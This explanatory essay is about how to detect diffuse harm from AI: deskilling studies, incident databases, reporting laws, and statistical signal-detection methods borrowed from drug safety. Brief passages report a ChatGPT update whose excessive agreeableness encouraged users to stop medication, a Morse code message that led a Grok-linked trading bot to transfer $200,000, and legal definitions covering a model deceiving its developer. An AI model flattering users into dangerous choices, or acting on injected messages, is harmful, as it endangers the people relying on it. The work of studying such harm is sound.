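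Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also thinks some confounding probably remains. She notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument. This matters because the centres were doing 74% more examinations, and doctors find less when they hurry. Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one. The centre with the highest detection rate before AI, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12 percentage points.

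All four centres in the study introduced AI within three weeks of one another, so no centre stayed without it to serve as a comparison. Any other change in Polish colonoscopy that winter would therefore look like an effect of AI.

Later research has not confirmed the loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval still allows for a fall to about 23%, and the measure leaves out smaller growths, which an inattentive doctor might be more likely to miss.

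The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rates in the first and last periods did not clearly differ. But these doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the end, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from relying on AI.

A Japanese hospital installed adenoma-detection AI in half of its examination rooms and compared them with the other rooms over three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues) analysed 4,712 matched patients and found that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline.

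*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to that study, notes that doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the usual quality measure could improve while patients were worse off. But cancers are generally harder to overlook than tiny growths, so such a large difference in cancer rates could also mean that sicker patients went to the rooms without AI, despite the matching.

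*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Given the problems with that study and the two later results, a lasting loss of skill is possible but unproven. A trial that randomly assigned whole clinics to get the software early or late would be much more informative than another before-and-after comparison.

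### Children of wrongly accused parents

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare-benefit fraudsters. It sometimes reclaimed a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature. Officials used a self-learning program to help choose which claims to check, but strict rules and the officials' own decisions caused much of the harm. Studies of the victims therefore measure the harm from the whole system and cannot show how much of it came from the program.

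GGZ Totaal, a Dutch mental health publication, reported that the authorities had removed 1,675 of the victims' children from their homes. That was just under 3% of the victims' almost 60,000 children. Nobody had yet compared that share with the share among similar families, so the count did not show whether more children had been removed than expected.

*Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by the Dutch statistics office CBS, examined child protection measures in general. These are court orders that limit parents' authority or transfer it to a guardian, and they include the cases in which a child leaves home. The study first compared victims of the childcare benefits scandal with other families that received childcare benefit in the same period. The victims had more child protection measures even before the tax authority wronged them, which CBS explained by characteristics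 such as single parenthood and low income.

CBS then matched the victims with similar unaffected families. In the three years after the wrongful decision, victims were no more likely than the matched families to have a child protection measure, and their rate was not significantly higher than before the decision. It also found no evidence of an effect among single parents, families with low incomes or families with a migration background.

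The result is a strong argument against blaming the scandal for all 1,675 removals, but a much weaker one for concluding that it caused none. One heading in the summary states that being a victim does not raise the chance of a child protection measure, while the text below it says only that the study found no evidence of an increase.

The small number of families is one reason for caution. CBS could use slightly under 5,000 of the more than 25,000 recognised victims, because it needed a reliable date for the first wrongful decision and several years of records around it. Suppose 200 of those 5,000 families would have had a measure within three years anyway. An increase of 20 families would be at least as hard to distinguish from chance as the 20 extra deaths at the invented hospitals. The same rate of increase among all 25,000 victims would affect 100 families.

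The numbers were even smaller for removals. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked how many children had been removed from their homes because of the scandal. The minister answered that too few families in the study had been through a removal to give a reliable result.

CBS also did not know how much each family had to repay. A demand for €1,500 and one for €50,000 counted as the same exposure, so averaging could hide a severe effect on the families with the largest debts. Victims whom the authorities had not yet recognised could end up in the comparison group, which would make the two groups look more alike.

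In *Verzoek extra expert (prof. Richard Gill) bij gesprek over uithuisplaatsingen* (2023), the members of parliament Kwint, Azarkan and Omtzigt asked their justice committee to hear the statistician Richard Gill alongside CBS because he had important reservations about the study. A government-appointed commission that spoke to parents and children later concluded that the wrongful demands for money had played a large part in the families' problems and therefore in the removals, many of which it considered avoidable.

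Reviewing individual cases did not settle the matter. Skipr's *Rechtspraak wil meer aandacht voor schulden bij jeugdzorg* reports that researchers working for the Dutch judiciary read the court files of 397 victims' children and found none whom a judge had removed solely because of money problems. But debt can lead to a child's removal without being the only reason in the file, for example by causing stress that a social worker then describes as neglect. The head of the judiciary's council conceded that the review gave a limited picture, according to Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site.

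The commission and CBS can both be right if the scandal led to removals in a minority of badly affected families, too few to show up among 5,000. If it caused a large share of all the removals, though, CBS should probably have seen at least some rise in child protection measures. Linking each recognised victim's family debt to later court orders would be a better test than either study.

### Chatbots and adolescent depression

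Few equivalent records exist for chatbots and mental health. Parikh and colleagues write that researchers have not yet established long-term cohorts that link AI use to health outcomes. Company figures on the share of users in distress cannot replace such cohorts because they do not show who was already unwell or what happened to users afterward.

Parikh and colleagues sketch a study that would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds never diagnosed with depression and follow their chatbot use for 12 months through self-reports and phone usage logs. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire for adolescents. The researchers would adjust for initial mental health, family circumstances, social media use and relationships with other teenagers.

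Using both a questionnaire and diagnoses avoids a problem with linking chatbot use to health records, where a diagnosis appears only if a teenager sees a doctor. If a chatbot takes the place of that visit, diagnoses could fall while depression rises. If a chatbot urges unhappy users to get help, diagnoses could rise while depression falls, making the chatbot look harmful in the records.

Mood and chatbot use can also affect each other repeatedly during the year. A teenager who feels low in March may use a chatbot more in April, which may change how she feels in May. Researchers who ignore her mood in March may blame the chatbot for a decline that had already begun. But if they simply hold mood constant throughout the year, their estimate may leave out the harm they are trying to measure.

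One solution is to weight the teenagers differently. Suppose that 100 teenagers feel low in March, and 80 of them use a chatbot in April while 20 do not. Each user gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 and each non-user a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, so that each group represents all 100. Researchers repeat this every month, using what they knew about each teenager up to that point. In the weighted data, past mood no longer predicts who uses the chatbot. The method still fails if an unmeasured event, such as a break-up, leads to both more chatbot use and depression.

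The amount of use also matters, because light use may help people and heavy use may harm them. Suppose 8% of non-users become depressed, compared with 6% of light users and 12% of heavy users. If there are twice as many light users as heavy users, the average for all users is also 8%, and comparing users with non-users would show no effect.

Researchers would also have to decide what a chatbot replaces. An hour with a chatbot could be harmful if it replaces an hour with friends, but beneficial if it replaces an hour of scrolling through upsetting videos. Parikh and colleagues list this displacement among the main difficulties, along with the fact that the chatbot will change during the study.

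Excluding teenagers with an earlier diagnosis makes it easier to tell whether depression came before or after chatbot use. But it leaves out young people who may be especially vulnerable. A reassuring result would not apply to them, so they would need a separate study that measured relapses instead of first episodes.

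## What incident reports record and leave out

Much of the current evidence about harm from deployed AI comes from incident reports, which describe individual events in which a system hurt somebody or nearly did. These reports are available sooner than the results of, for example, a cohort study of chatbots and depression, which would take years. Volunteers and international bodies collect them from the news, and some companies must legally file them.

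### What counts as an incident

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to a person or group, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm but has not.

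The AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor began building in 2018, covers "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by deployed AI systems. Other schemes use their own definitions of an incident, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on a definition.

Both definitions are broad enough to include diffuse harm. A hospital program that raises the death rate by a tenth indirectly leads to injury to a group of people, so it meets the OECD's definition. Such cases go unrecorded because somebody has to notice the harm and connect it to an AI system before anyone can apply the definition.

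### How a news story becomes an entry

The OECD's monitor collects its entries automatically. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into events. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and if most of an event's articles get a different label from the event itself, the event takes that label. Another model writes a summary from three of the articles and merges the event with any earlier entry that matches.

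The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Four days is long enough for news coverage of a car crash, but coverage of an insurer's refusals may begin with a complaint and continue through a leak, a lawsuit and a settlement. The monitor could miss that story for a year and then record it as three separate events.

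OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, but many involve no actual harm. Of the nine dated 2 December, six are hazards, including the Greek prime minister's warning to students about deepfakes and Elon Musk's warning about human extinction. The other three are incidents, comprising two copyright disputes and a break-in at an internet provider.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports of the same event under one incident number. Each event counts once, no matter how many people it affected. One entry from November 2026 covers a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims, and another covers a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone.

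### What the counts measure

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and, according to Globaia, 362 for 2025. The news site Cybernews counted 346 for 2025, according to TechRound. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database keeps updating its figures for past years, so such differences are to be expected.

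The number of incidents in 2026 is not yet settled. The database had reached incident 1361 by the end of January, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026, and incident 1828 by mid-November. Many of these 467 new entries describe older events. Of the first 119 dated entries that editors added from May to July, 47 describe events from before 2026, including one from 2020. If the proportion is the same across all 467, about 280 describe events from 2026. That is fewer than the 362 for 2025, but it is not evidence that harm has fallen, because late reports will keep raising the 2026 total for years.

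The counts also depend on where editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes noticing reports of fake election videos in Kosovo and then working backwards through the local press. As a result, Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, accounts for at least 15 of the 148 entries added from May to July. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

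The Kosovo search also shows how much the database can miss when the English-language press doesn't cover an event. Most of the events it found had received little or no foreign media coverage, and they entered the database because one person looked for them. Nobody has done the same for most other countries. The OECD's monitor draws on news from around the world and probably has less of this bias, but it still depends on a local outlet covering the story.

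Journalists prefer sudden events with a victim or a picture. A robotaxi that drives onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ends up in a waterway makes the news the same day. Fake videos are also easy to report, because the video is the evidence and the person in it can deny saying the words. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* finds that systems that generate video, voices or images account for about half of reported incidents. Of the 148 entries from May to July, 27 concern scams and impersonation, and only five concern jobs, prices or profiling.

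Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harm to workers in both collections. The AI Incident Database had no filter for such harm, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "firing", read the results and found 57 that concerned work. The OECD's monitor listed workers as affected in 600 American entries from January 2023 to August 2024, but 35% of these were about future threats, compared with 25% in the monitor as a whole. Neither collection could have recorded the earlier example of a firm that hires 40 beginners instead of 50.

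Diffuse harm sometimes enters incident records through a lawsuit. On 1 December 2026, the OECD's monitor recorded a suit by parents in eight US states who allege that Google's Gemini tools in schools erode students' critical thinking. The monitor's software classified this as an incident, although no court had tested the claim. The entry records a possible harm to a large part of a generation as one event and does not show how many students, if any, think less well than they otherwise would.

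Weighting incident reports by severity does not account for diffuse harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate each incident in the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. It acknowledges that a scale for individual incidents does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement.

### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

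Legal duties could in principle fill some of these gaps, because companies know things about their products that journalists do not. Three laws matter most:

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | No general duty to publish |
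| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No general duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only an anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
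| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only through the office's annual reports |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, to report serious incidents. The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

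In December 2026, that duty probably applies to almost nobody. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed other parts of the act, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies as sections 1 to 3 of chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date did not formally change. But the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and providers probably don't have to report on high-risk systems until those rules apply.

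They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market before the 2027 date falls under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a modification. Regulators may not be ready, since only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the bodies that will oversee the act as of June 2026, according to Forkast.

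According to the National Law Review, the incident-reporting duty on providers of the largest general-purpose models has not changed. It is the duty that matters most for chatbots, but its scope is disputed even for dramatic events. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be.

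Under California's law, in force since January 2026, a critical safety incident is one of four things: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Members of the public can also report incidents. New York's law, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

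### A small rise in wrong denials

Suppose a health insurer decides a million claims a year, and its staff wrongly deny 2% of them. The insurer buys an AI program that raises the share to 2.2%, so wrong denials rise from 20,000 a year to 22,000. If one in a hundred leads to a death, 220 patients die a year instead of 200.

This is an incident under the OECD's definition because the program's use has led to injury to a group of people. The monitor will not record it unless a news outlet reports it, and none will unless somebody has compared the error rates. The AI Incident Database would also accept the case, but somebody would have to submit it. If a bereaved family sued and a newspaper covered the suit, each collection might gain an entry about one patient. There would be only about a 9% chance that this patient's wrong denial was among the 2,000 extra ones.

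The EU's rules would exclude many insurers. The act's list of high-risk uses covers the pricing of health insurance and decisions about eligibility for public health services, but it does not clearly cover a private insurer's decisions on claims. If the insurer were public and its program were covered, the provider would have to report a death once it suspected a causal link to the program. A provider that knew the error rate had risen would have some reason to suspect the program in all 220 deaths, but one that had never compared the rates would have no particular reason to suspect it in any of them and might never learn that the patients had died.

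The clause on fundamental rights is more promising, because an infringement can consist of a pattern of decisions. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the European Commission's draft guidance treats credit scoring that systematically excludes certain groups as a reportable infringement. If the extra 2,000 denials fell mainly on one ethnic group, the provider might have to report them even if it had traced no deaths to them. It would still need to look for the pattern. The July amendments make it easier to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, but Orrick points out that they do not require anyone to do so. If the extra denials were spread evenly across the population, this clause would not apply.

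California's law would not cover the case. The insurer is not a frontier developer, and the underlying model's developer would have nothing to report either. The program's extra deaths would pass 50 in the third year, but they would not come from a single incident, and wrongly refusing a claim is not conduct the law lists. New York's law is no better suited. Legislators wrote both laws for catastrophes, so the gap reflects the laws' purpose rather than a drafting error.

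### The case for collecting incidents

McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies repeat one another's mistakes because they have no common record of what went wrong. This is a better argument than McGregor's claim that the AI Incident Database is "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", which is too strong given Atherton's warning about clusters.

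An incident report can show how a failure happened, which a difference in rates usually cannot. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, also crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. A comparison of injury rates might show that delivery robots make pavements more dangerous, but to fix the robots, engineers need to know what went wrong, such as a failure to detect glass.

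Reports can also reveal harms that nobody had thought to measure. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. No official statistic would have shown a rise in thefts by this method. Even for diffuse harm, a few vivid cases can suggest which outcome to study, as the suicides in chatbot lawsuits have done.

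McGregor's main example is aviation, which became very safe partly because the industry records and analyses its failures. People report mistakes because they know the purpose is to prevent a recurrence rather than to punish someone. Aircraft and training also improved over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from reporting. But there is good evidence that aviation reporting can be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the aviation regulator. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

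Bird strikes are unusually easy to report because a pilot often sees or hears the bird, and a mechanic may find the dent. American hospitals failed to capture about half of the harm events that HHS OIG checked, often because staff had not recognised them as harm. A wrong denial by an insurer's software is even harder to recognise, since the patient sees only a letter that looks like any other refusal. Aviation's record therefore strongly supports reporting crashes of driverless cars, but it gives little reason to expect that reports will reveal diffuse harm.

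### Which reforms would help with diffuse harm

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a mixed system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, professionals could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have a separate channel. All reports would share a standard format, an independent agency would investigate the most significant cases, and software might collect some data automatically. CSET argues that each kind of reporting is inadequate alone. In health care, for example, voluntary schemes missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

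A public channel could help detect wrong insurance denials if the form asked about all of them, whatever the cause. Patients know that the insurer refused them, even if they cannot tell whether software was responsible, so a 10% rise in wrong denials might then appear as a rise in complaints. The channel would not help a job applicant or emergency patient whom an algorithm ranked slightly too low, because neither knows there is anything to report. Automatic collection is more useful for those cases if it records every decision. If it records only failures, somebody must first define and detect them.

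Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that the designer of a system has to make:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether they concern safety, rights or security
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who learns the reporter's identity
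- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information or ordering an audit

They find that reporting systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer reports that might get them fined. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists both early detection of risks and accountability as aims of Article 73. These aims are hard to combine for harm that only the provider could detect, because a provider that never compares its error rates has nothing to report.

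For diffuse harm, the most important choice is probably how close to harm an event must come before it has to be reported. Wei and Heim distinguish an incident from a flaw, which is a condition of the system that can lead to incidents. An error rate of 2.2% instead of 2.0% is a flaw. A duty to report flaws would therefore cover the insurer's program without anyone having to show which patients it harmed. Under a similar European rule, medical device manufacturers must already report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents, even if none is serious. Extending that rule to insurance, hiring and benefits would do more to address diffuse harm than requiring deaths to be reported within three days instead of 10.

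Incident reporting would also benefit from more sources of information. Wei and Heim describe how American pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and several government agencies, because the harm can appear far from the sprayed field. Harm from AI can also appear far from where a system is used, but most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society groups, which seldom hold medical or payroll records.

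McGregor's own, less ambitious advice in June 2026 was that governments should begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because officials have decades of experience sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies resist it less. McGregor sees H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress that month, as a possible path from there to broader federal reporting. This approach is politically sensible, but it leaves diffuse harms until last and starts where companies can already find many cases. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents, most of them not known to have caused any real-world harm.

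McGregor thinks companies should collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Liability is a realistic concern. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask for any frank internal account of a failure. But a company that follows McGregor's advice may fix its product without telling anyone how many people it harmed, which would prevent outsiders from checking the fix and competitors from learning from it.

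McGregor also notes that many companies already keep what he calls incident analogues, such as user complaints and bug reports, and he considers them underdeveloped in policy. The insurer in the example would have thousands of letters from patients disputing refusals. Few of the patients would mention AI, and hardly any of the letters would qualify as incidents under current laws.

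## Finding a pattern in many weak reports

Drug regulators have worked with letters like the insurer's for decades. A report that a patient fell ill after taking a drug rarely proves that the drug was responsible, because people also fall ill without it. But a regulator with thousands of reports can look for a signal, which is a pattern stronger than chance would explain. A signal is a reason to do a proper study, though it doesn't prove that the drug caused the illness.

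### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Doctors discovered the harm from thalidomide case by case. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Some of their babies had hands or feet that grew almost directly from the trunk, a malformation most doctors had never seen. In 1961 a doctor in Germany and another in Australia each connected several such births with the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany that November. By then it had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Doctors could easily attribute individual cases to the drug because babies hardly ever have this malformation without it.

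Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, caused heart attacks, which are common among older people anyway. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) studied 1.4 million Californians who had used painkillers of this type. They found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, only 68 of them in patients taking Vioxx at the time. Vioxx users had about 1.34 times the risk of people who had stopped taking such painkillers more than two months earlier. This implies about 17 more cases than expected among Vioxx users, an excess that a cardiologist who saw all 8,143 patients would have had little chance of noticing.

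The first strong evidence came from a randomised trial in which heart attacks were five times as common with a high dose of Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so the difference might have arisen because naproxen protected the heart. Graham and colleagues found no such protection. Naproxen users had a slightly higher risk than former users. The risk with Vioxx was 1.59 times the risk with celecoxib, a similar drug (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32), and 3.58 times at high doses. Merck withdrew Vioxx after a placebo-controlled trial of 2,586 patients recorded 45 cardiovascular events among those taking the drug and 25 among those taking the placebo.

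Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx led to between 88,000 and 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They used relative risks from Merck's trials, which were 2 for standard doses and 5 for high doses. The range reflects only uncertainty about how often such patients would have had heart attacks anyway. Their own patient records gave lower relative risks of 1.23 and 3.00 compared with former users, which would reduce the estimate to roughly 31,000 to 50,000. Even that is several times the number of children thalidomide harmed, although hardly any of the cases would have looked unusual to a doctor.

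### Comparing the mix of complaints

Some harms are common enough to produce many reports, but too ordinary for any one report to prove much. Analysts often don't know how many people used a product or how many kept quiet about a problem. They therefore compare the mix of complaints about different products instead of the number. Here is an invented example with two chatbots:

| | Dangerous medical advice | Everything else | All complaints |
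|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Chatbot B | 80 | 3,920 | 4,000 |

The reporting ratio is the share of A's complaints that concern the harm, divided by the same share for B:

reporting ratio = (60 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (80 ÷ 4,000) = 0.06 ÷ 0.02 = 3

When there are many products, analysts compare one with all the others combined. Under a common rule in drug safety, a ratio of at least two, based on at least three reports, counts as a signal if chance is unlikely to explain it. The 95% confidence interval here is about 2.2 to 4.2, so chatbot A would qualify even though B has more complaints about medical advice.

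A ratio of 3 does not mean that A's advice is three times as dangerous, because the ratio also depends on what makes people complain. In each row of this table, B's share stays at 2%:

| Chatbot A | Medical complaints | All complaints | Share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 1,000 | 6% | 3.0 |
| As above, with a form that quadruples every kind of complaint | 240 | 4,000 | 6% | 3.0 |
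| As above, with a form that brings in mostly minor complaints | 90 | 6,000 | 1.5% | 0.75 |
| No more dangerous than B | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.0 |
| No more dangerous than B, after a news story about its medical advice | 60 | 1,040 | 5.8% | 2.9 |

If an easier complaint form increases all complaints by the same proportion, the share that are serious stays the same. But people who would never fill in a long form about a slow reply may click a button, while people with a serious grievance would have complained anyway. Serious complaints then make up a smaller share of the total, and a more dangerous chatbot with the easier form can look safer than its rival.

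Publicity alone can create a signal. In the last row, 40 more people reported bad advice only because of a news story, and their reports raised the ratio from 1 to 2.9. An analyst can partly check for this by using only complaints made before the story appeared.

The ratio also can't detect a product that gets worse in every way at once. If an update doubled every kind of harm from chatbot A, complaints of every kind would double and the ratio would still be 3. The ratio can't detect a fault that A and B share, either.

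### Checking reports as they arrive

A regulator that wants to act early has to keep checking the reports, and each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. A test's 5% risk of a false alarm applies only if the analyst runs it once. If she repeats it at evenly spaced points as reports accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% with ten checks and about 32% with 50, and it approaches 100% if she never stops.

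Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, avoid this by treating each report as a bet. Suppose that people under 25 make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and an analyst wants to know whether they file more than 20% of the complaints. She starts with one imaginary dollar and bets all of her money on each complaint. If the complaint comes from someone under 25, her money grows to 1.8 times what it was, and otherwise it shrinks to 0.8 times. If young people file exactly 20% of complaints, the average result is:

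0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

The bet is then fair, and if young people file fewer complaints than that, she loses money on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, someone who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 times her original money. The analyst can therefore check after every complaint and raise the alarm when she reaches 20 dollars, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm however long she continues.

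The test can also be fast. If young people actually file half of the complaints, each pair of complaints multiplies her money by about 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44, so she reaches 20 dollars after about 17 complaints.

Testing many groups also increases the risk of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use the standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the analyst needs 580 dollars before she can raise the alarm about any of them. Because her money grows by multiplication, reaching 580 dollars takes about 35 complaints instead of 17. Watching 1,000 types of complaint in each of the 29 groups would require only about 73 complaints of the relevant type.

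### A test for groups that suffer more

The full method covers complaints about one system, such as a bank's lending software. It requires knowing what share of the system's users belongs to each group. After each new complaint, the algorithm updates each group's winnings and adjusts the size of the next bet. It flags a group once there is enough evidence that the group's share of complaints exceeds its share of users by more than a chosen factor, β.

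Dai and colleagues tried this test and two simpler versions on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS, the American system for reporting illness after vaccination, and processed them in the order they arrived. With β between 2 and 3, the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, which corresponds to dates between 22 February and 20 April 2021. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May and early June, around the time regulators authorised vaccination from the age of 12.

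This is quick, but Dai and colleagues already knew which illness to look for. They suggest that doctors' published case reports would have pointed an administrator to myocarditis early in 2021. A bigger limitation is that young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine. Their large share of the reports was a good reason to investigate, but showing that the vaccine was responsible required comparing their rate after vaccination with the usual rate in young men.

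The other trial of the method used data on 183,000 people whom three large American lenders refused a mortgage in 2019. Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so Dai and colleagues simulated the complaints. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income, and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

With β at 1.2, the betting test flagged its first group after an average of about 400 to 640 complaints, depending on who complained. In that group, harmful refusals were 65–70% more common than average. With β at 1.8, the test needed between 4,600 and 16,400 complaints. If 1% of the 183,000 had complained, there would have been 1,830 complaints a year. At that rate, the test would have taken roughly three or four months with β at 1.2, and two and a half to nine years with β at 1.8.

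In one simulation, every applicant who was refused a loan complained, whether or not the refusal was justified, and the test still found groups with a much higher risk. This is promising for measuring diffuse harm, because applicants can report a refusal without knowing that people like them do worse than others.

The main assumption concerns how readily different groups complain. If a group complains at most b times as often as average for the same amount of harm, then:

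relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

Relative risk here is the group's risk divided by the average for all users. Suppose women over 65 make up 10% of applicants but file more than 17.5% of complaints, so that β is 1.75. If they complain at most 1.25 times as readily as others, their risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If they complain 1.75 times as readily, the complaints are no evidence of extra harm. We can't tell from the complaints alone which is true. In one simulation, people with weak finances complained the most, and the fastest of the three tests flagged groups whose risk was on average only 5% above normal.

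The method will not flag a group that suffers more but seldom complains, perhaps because the form is only in English. The basic version also assumes that each complaint is independent of earlier ones, so an organised campaign could trigger a false alarm. And if harm falls equally on every group, no group stands out.

Dai and colleagues point out that a group can be defined by something other than demographics, such as having received a particular batch of a medicine. A chatbot company could similarly treat the users of each new version as a group while only some users have that version. A flag would then suggest that the update had made the product worse, although new features can also prompt complaints.

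### Who would collect the reports

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose permanent reporting systems through which anyone affected by a particular AI system could report an experience with it. An administrator would look for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns would lead to action, such as reverting the AI system to an earlier version. They knew of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

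Social media posts sometimes reveal a pattern informally. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and users posted examples in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, some of them over several weeks, but no comparable response followed. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people had encountered the excessive agreeableness, while Reddit threads and magazine features presented the delusions as a set of personal stories. They acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix.

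*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses software to sort large numbers of online posts about AI by the type of concern. This can reveal a problem as soon as users mention it, without waiting for a journalist to report it. The paper describes the method as a way of scouting for new harms. That is about as much as the method can do, because posts that spread widely tend to be funny or shocking, and nobody knows how many users had the same problem but didn't post about it.

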